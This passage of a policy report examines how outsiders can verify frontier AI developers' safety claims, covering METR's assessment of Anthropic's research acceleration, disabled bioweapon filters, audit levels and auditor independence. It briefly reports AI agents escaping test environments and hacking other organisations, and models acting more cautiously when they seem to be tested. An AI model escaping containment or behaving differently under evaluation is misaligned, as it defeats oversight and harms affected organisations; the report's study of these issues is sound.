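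On the same day in November, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of the team judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) gave the doubling national coverage. But the estimate can't prove the August statement wrong, because it describes October, while the August report covered models up to mid-July, and because its comparison period is not the one in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's private wording is better evidence against that statement.

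Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

#### How Anthropic responded

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of applying the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

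Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the company's documents for investors. In an earlier version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. But in a safety document dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

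Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the answer then depends on which question the company chooses to ask. Four days before the announcement, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, compared the policy with METR's figures and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

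METR (2026) had already criticized how Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research. In May, it reviewed the company's February report and found that the report's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the report's public version in response. Anthropic also rewrote the threshold between the February and August reports, so the two reports used different thresholds.

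Anthropic might not break the law by violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher describes that framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, but METR agreed that the risk was low, so the case that the August report violated this ban would be weak.

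#### The pressure to find nothing

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

His account suggests that any company that judges itself faces a trade-off. If crossing a threshold has serious consequences, the company has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Softening the consequences, as Anthropic did in February 2026, makes it easier for the company to be honest about its models, but the threshold then restrains it less. Anthropic's admission in November came after that change, although METR's review and the legal duty to be accurate with investors may have done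 more to prompt it.

METR could argue about the figure of 1.97 because Anthropic's policy set a numerical threshold of two. Google DeepMind had removed its own example of a doubling from version 3.0 of its framework, so a reviewer would have found it much harder to show that the company had crossed its threshold.

### What developers reported about themselves

Much of the evidence against the developers came from their own publications. For example, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its report that its safeguards might seem to fall short. Critics can find more failures at companies that publish more, so a count of known failures will make the most open developers look worst.

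Anthropic's August report contained a more serious admission than the one about research speed. The company uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from then until April 2026. During those eleven months, a reader of the company's policy would have had no reason to doubt that the filters were on.

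*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. The earlier rating was wrong even though nobody appears to have lied. Penalties for false statements would not have prevented a mistake like this, but a routine check that the filters were running might have caught it within days. The disclosure doesn't establish that anyone misused the gap, and contractors are probably less likely than the general public to try.

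In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for revealing alarming information that "it did not have to disclose". He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to tell the public about all of them. His praise is conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst. The embarrassing facts in the August report are some evidence of candour, since a company that wanted only to look good would have cut them, but outsiders can't see what else the report might have contained.

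OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems, Reuters reported in December. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and METR conducted a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

These disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than the one about the filters. When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation may notice and go public, so the developer has less to gain by staying silent. Outsiders are unlikely to find out that a filter was switched off inside the company, so a developer's willingness to report break-ins gives little assurance that it would report a disabled filter.

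Reporting an incident can also expose a developer to investigation. According to the Reuters story, which cited Bloomberg, the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026. Regulators should investigate incidents like these, and the publicity may push other developers to contain their tests better. But if only the companies that report incidents face investigation, others will learn to say less or to look less hard for problems. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided to keep quiet, and an outsider who relies on self-reporting cannot tell which.

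## Whether outside audits of AI developers would do better

An auditor who could read a developer's incident logs and question its staff would have a fair chance of learning why the company had disclosed no incidents. Today, an auditor's ability to do that depends on how much access the developer allows and who hires the auditor.

### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed plan, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes third-party audits with deep access to a developer's non-public information. It would let auditors choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, so they could say that a test was too weak. The yearly audit in Illinois covers compliance with the company's own framework and does not give auditors that mandate.

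Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can mislead readers about the rest. For example, Anthropic's contractor conversations ran without biological weapons filters for eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot during that time would probably have found the filters working and signed an accurate, reassuring report. Because findings can go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

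They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information, written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
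| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, failures to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
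| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. It describes the cost estimates as very uncertain, but even $1 million is only 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under the state laws.

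Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields. AAL-1 would reveal something new about a model's behaviour but little about whether the company follows a management standard it cites. AAL-2 is the first level that would help much with the latter, because auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and compare its written policies with what staff do.

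### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is probably the best example of deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

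This resembled AAL-2 in length and depth, though it covered a single question. Midway through, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Brundage and colleagues list records of this division among the things an AAL-2 auditor should see. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

METR alone decided what to conclude, but Anthropic decided which non-public evidence the public could see. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It did so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than not knowing that anything is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

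Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined because publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026) wrote back on 4 December to ask for a confidential copy within a week. He argued that a reason to keep evidence from the public is not a reason to keep it from his committee. This seems right, because a trade secret can justify redacting the public version but is a much weaker reason to withhold the full text from a public body that can keep it confidential.

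#### How independent METR is

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. During the Anthropic assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

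These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it objected to the overall argument and to the small sample and framing of a staff survey the report relied on. It later concluded, also unwelcomely for Anthropic, that the company might already have crossed its research threshold. Outsiders can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make, but a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published these findings.

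Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and even an evaluator that takes no fee needs that access.

Voluntary access also gives an uneven picture of the industry. METR's *Updates* lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic's work in 2026 and two of OpenAI's, but none devoted to another developer, though METR has previously run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies that most need an outside check may be the least likely to invite one.

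Giving auditors deep access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. An auditor holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, so the trade associations' warnings about leaks have some basis.

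### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on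 safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company has to be able to punish employees who mishandle secrets, and talking to an evaluator cannot excuse every disclosure. But whichever account is right, other employees may conclude that telling an evaluator too much could get them fired. They would then answer only what they were asked, and an auditor who didn't already know about a problem would be unlikely to hear of it.

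OpenAI does not appear to have stopped working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. But the exercise examined the system as it stood in July or earlier, so it provides little evidence of how freely staff have talked since October.

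California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. Adding auditors to the list would help, as would a written agreement, made before the audit, on what staff may tell them.

### Who chooses and pays

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators in the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem in the same announcement and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

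In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them, which is good reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Under pooled payment, every developer would pay into a common fund, and someone else would pick the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would handle both funding and accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3 and above, but at lower levels they rely more on disclosure and on standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

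Pooled payment would not help much if the company could still deny the auditor access. METR's position suggests that depending on a company for access can put pressure on an auditor even when no fee is involved, so an auditor also needs a legal right to enter and to see documents. Illinois will give its auditors this right from 2028.

Job offers create a third kind of pressure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. He argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former employees of a developer may not audit it and auditors may not take a job with a company they have audited.

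In a field this small, a two-year ban would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, shows how much they move between employers. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The ban would make auditors more independent, but their knowledge of how a developer works would be two years old when they started.

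### Licensed verifiers, insurers and a standards body

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) accept that private firms will do the checking and want the state to license those firms. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the government would set safety outcomes, and licensed IVOs would compete to certify developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version of it into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than a government agency and to update their methods faster.

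Competition between independent verification organisations (IVOs) could also make audits worse. Developers would often prefer a lenient IVO to a strict one, and they could choose between them, just as European carmakers could choose the national authority that approved their cars. Licensing IVOs helps only if the government is willing to withdraw the licence of one that passes every developer.

The strength of this temptation depends partly on the reward for certification. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have let developers earn protection from injury lawsuits by meeting standards set by a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. A lenient certificate might have saved a company billions of dollars after a disaster and left the people it harmed to bear the loss. Connecticut's new AI law is more cautious. It sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state's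 consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely, so a judge could still hear evidence that the certifier had missed something. The federal FRONTIER Act would also use licensed IVOs, but only for the largest developers.

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money and so has a reason to investigate that an auditor paid by the developer lacks. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. If a catastrophe caused $50 billion in damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear only one-fiftieth of the loss. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent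 damaging a customer's systems.

An industry standards body has been under discussion since Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026. Such a body could give auditors the common tests they lack, but its value would depend on who controlled it. Offshore drilling had a similar body, the American Petroleum Institute, and its standards drifted towards what almost every operator could already meet. AI developers would have to supply much of the expertise, but they would not need to hold a majority of the votes or accredit the auditors.

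Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This is perhaps the remedy that the others most need. Cooling-off rules, licences and pooled payment remove reasons to be lenient, but only someone who re-examines an auditor's work can tell whether it was done well.

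### Too few auditors and immature methods

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to files, because a million documents are about as useful to them as none. But the law professor Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors in a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who work beside a company's staff for months may come to like them too much to criticise them.

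METR's assessment gives a rough idea of the labour involved. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. If each of the ten subjects in an SB 53 framework took as long at each of six developers, yearly audits would need more than 30 full-time specialists. Some subjects would take much less time, and even 30 specialists would be possible. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money may be less of an obstacle than finding people who understand both frontier models and auditing and don't already work for a developer.

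A deeper problem is the evaluation methods. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Most evaluations are behavioural tests, in which someone gives the model tasks and records what it does. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the usual statistical rule. If users later made a million similar requests, as many as 1,000 could succeed. Even this limit assumes that real attackers resemble the testers. If a law requires a finding on whether a company has catastrophic risk under control, that finding is much broader than the test can support.

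Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A model may learn to detect a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to do so.

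Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't expect to be observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, since random samples of real use measure how often a known failure occurs, while designed tests look for unknown ones.

These difficulties matter much less for a compliance audit, because an auditor can find out who approved a release or whether a filter was on without new science.

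A badly designed audit law can still achieve very little. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so nobody can tell how many of the others broke it.

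#### Who benefits from audits

Many of the people calling for audits would gain from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House agreement on AI and asks who audits the auditors. Her article discloses that Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more auditing, accreditation and clearer insurance coverage, and its contributors include people from METR, UL Solutions (a testing company) and an AI insurance firm.

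These interests are a reason to look closely at recommendations that create paid work without making anyone answer for its quality. They don't make the arguments wrong, just as the cost of audits doesn't refute the developers' objections. Developers also have their own use for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes some third-party assessments as a way of adding expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. Such work may make a model safer, but it is closer to contracting than to auditing, and a developer should not present it as an independent check.

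### Options short of a full audit

Several measures cheaper than an AAL-2 audit would make a citation more informative, and legislators could introduce most of them before the supply of auditors grows.

**Naming editions and clauses.** A law could require a developer that cites a standard to give the edition, the clauses it follows, the systems they cover and the clauses it leaves out. For example, the developer might have to write that it follows every control in Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 on the computers that store its model weights, except for two that it lists. "Informed by NIST's framework" would no longer be enough. This would take some staff and legal time and reveal a little to attackers, although a confidential annex could hold the sensitive parts. Nobody would have checked the claim, but a court or an employee could recognise a false one, and outsiders could look up the clauses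 and judge whether they were demanding enough. A developer might respond by citing fewer standards, but that would be more honest than citing them vaguely.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company personally certify its financial reports. A similar signed statement about an AI framework would give a senior person a strong reason to ask whether the controls exist. It would probably improve conformity, as Responsible Care's signed reports may have reduced accidents, and would require little beyond the internal checks an executive would want before signing. But it is weak verification. Anthropic's executives could have signed in good faith that the biological weapons filters were running, because the company hadn't noticed the gap. The statement should therefore include what someone checked and when, as well as what the executive believes.

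**Random government inspection.** Suppose a framework contains 50 claims that an inspector can check, and a government team picks 10 of them at random each year. If five of the 50 are false, the team has a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 20% in any year and 67% over five years. Inspection is better at exposing general sloppiness than a single lie. Still, under the earlier assumptions about lost business and lawsuits, even a 20% chance would make lying unprofitable, though it would not if the fine were the only penalty.

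Random inspections have reduced injuries in dangerous workplaces, and no developer could choose or dismiss a government inspector. A team of ten specialists, at an assumed $400,000 each including overheads, would cost the public $4 million a year. The government would have to compete with developers to recruit them, and protect any secrets they saw.

An accredited laboratory could test a few claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted. It might rerun a published test of refusals to see whether the model reaches the developer's stated threshold. It might also send a harmless trigger message through every route into a model, including contractors' accounts, to check whether the filters respond. Each round would probably cost less than an AAL-1 audit, once someone had written the test and accredited the laboratories. The developer should not choose the claims, because it would choose the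 ones it was sure to pass.

| Option | Adequacy | Conformity | Verification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming editions and clauses | Outsiders can judge the standard, which stays as weak or strong as before | Some gain, because the promise is definite | None directly, but later checks become possible | Staff and legal time |
| Signed executive statement | No gain | Probably some gain, because a named person is responsible | Weak | Internal checks before signing |
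| Random government inspection | No gain unless inspectors may criticise the standard | Deterrence, if penalties are large enough | Strong for the claims sampled | A few million dollars of public money a year; scarce staff |
| Accredited testing of selected claims | Little gain, unless a public body sets the pass mark | Good for the claims tested | Strong, but narrow | Writing tests, accrediting laboratories and paying for each round |
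| AAL-2 audit | Some gain, if auditors may set their own criteria | Good in the areas examined | Fairly strong, except against sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more for each audit; very scarce staff |

The measures work better together. Developers should first name the clauses they claim to meet, because inspectors and laboratories need a definite claim to check. This step needs no new institution. A regulator could then choose claims at random, send the technical ones to an accredited laboratory and give the rest to its own inspectors. Developers would share the cost through a common fund.

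Even this combination would do little to settle whether a developer's safety commitments are adequate. A testing laboratory can confirm that a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, as the developer promised. An IVO or an AAL-2 auditor could offer an opinion on whether 80% is enough, but could enforce a limit only after a legislature or a public agency had set one.
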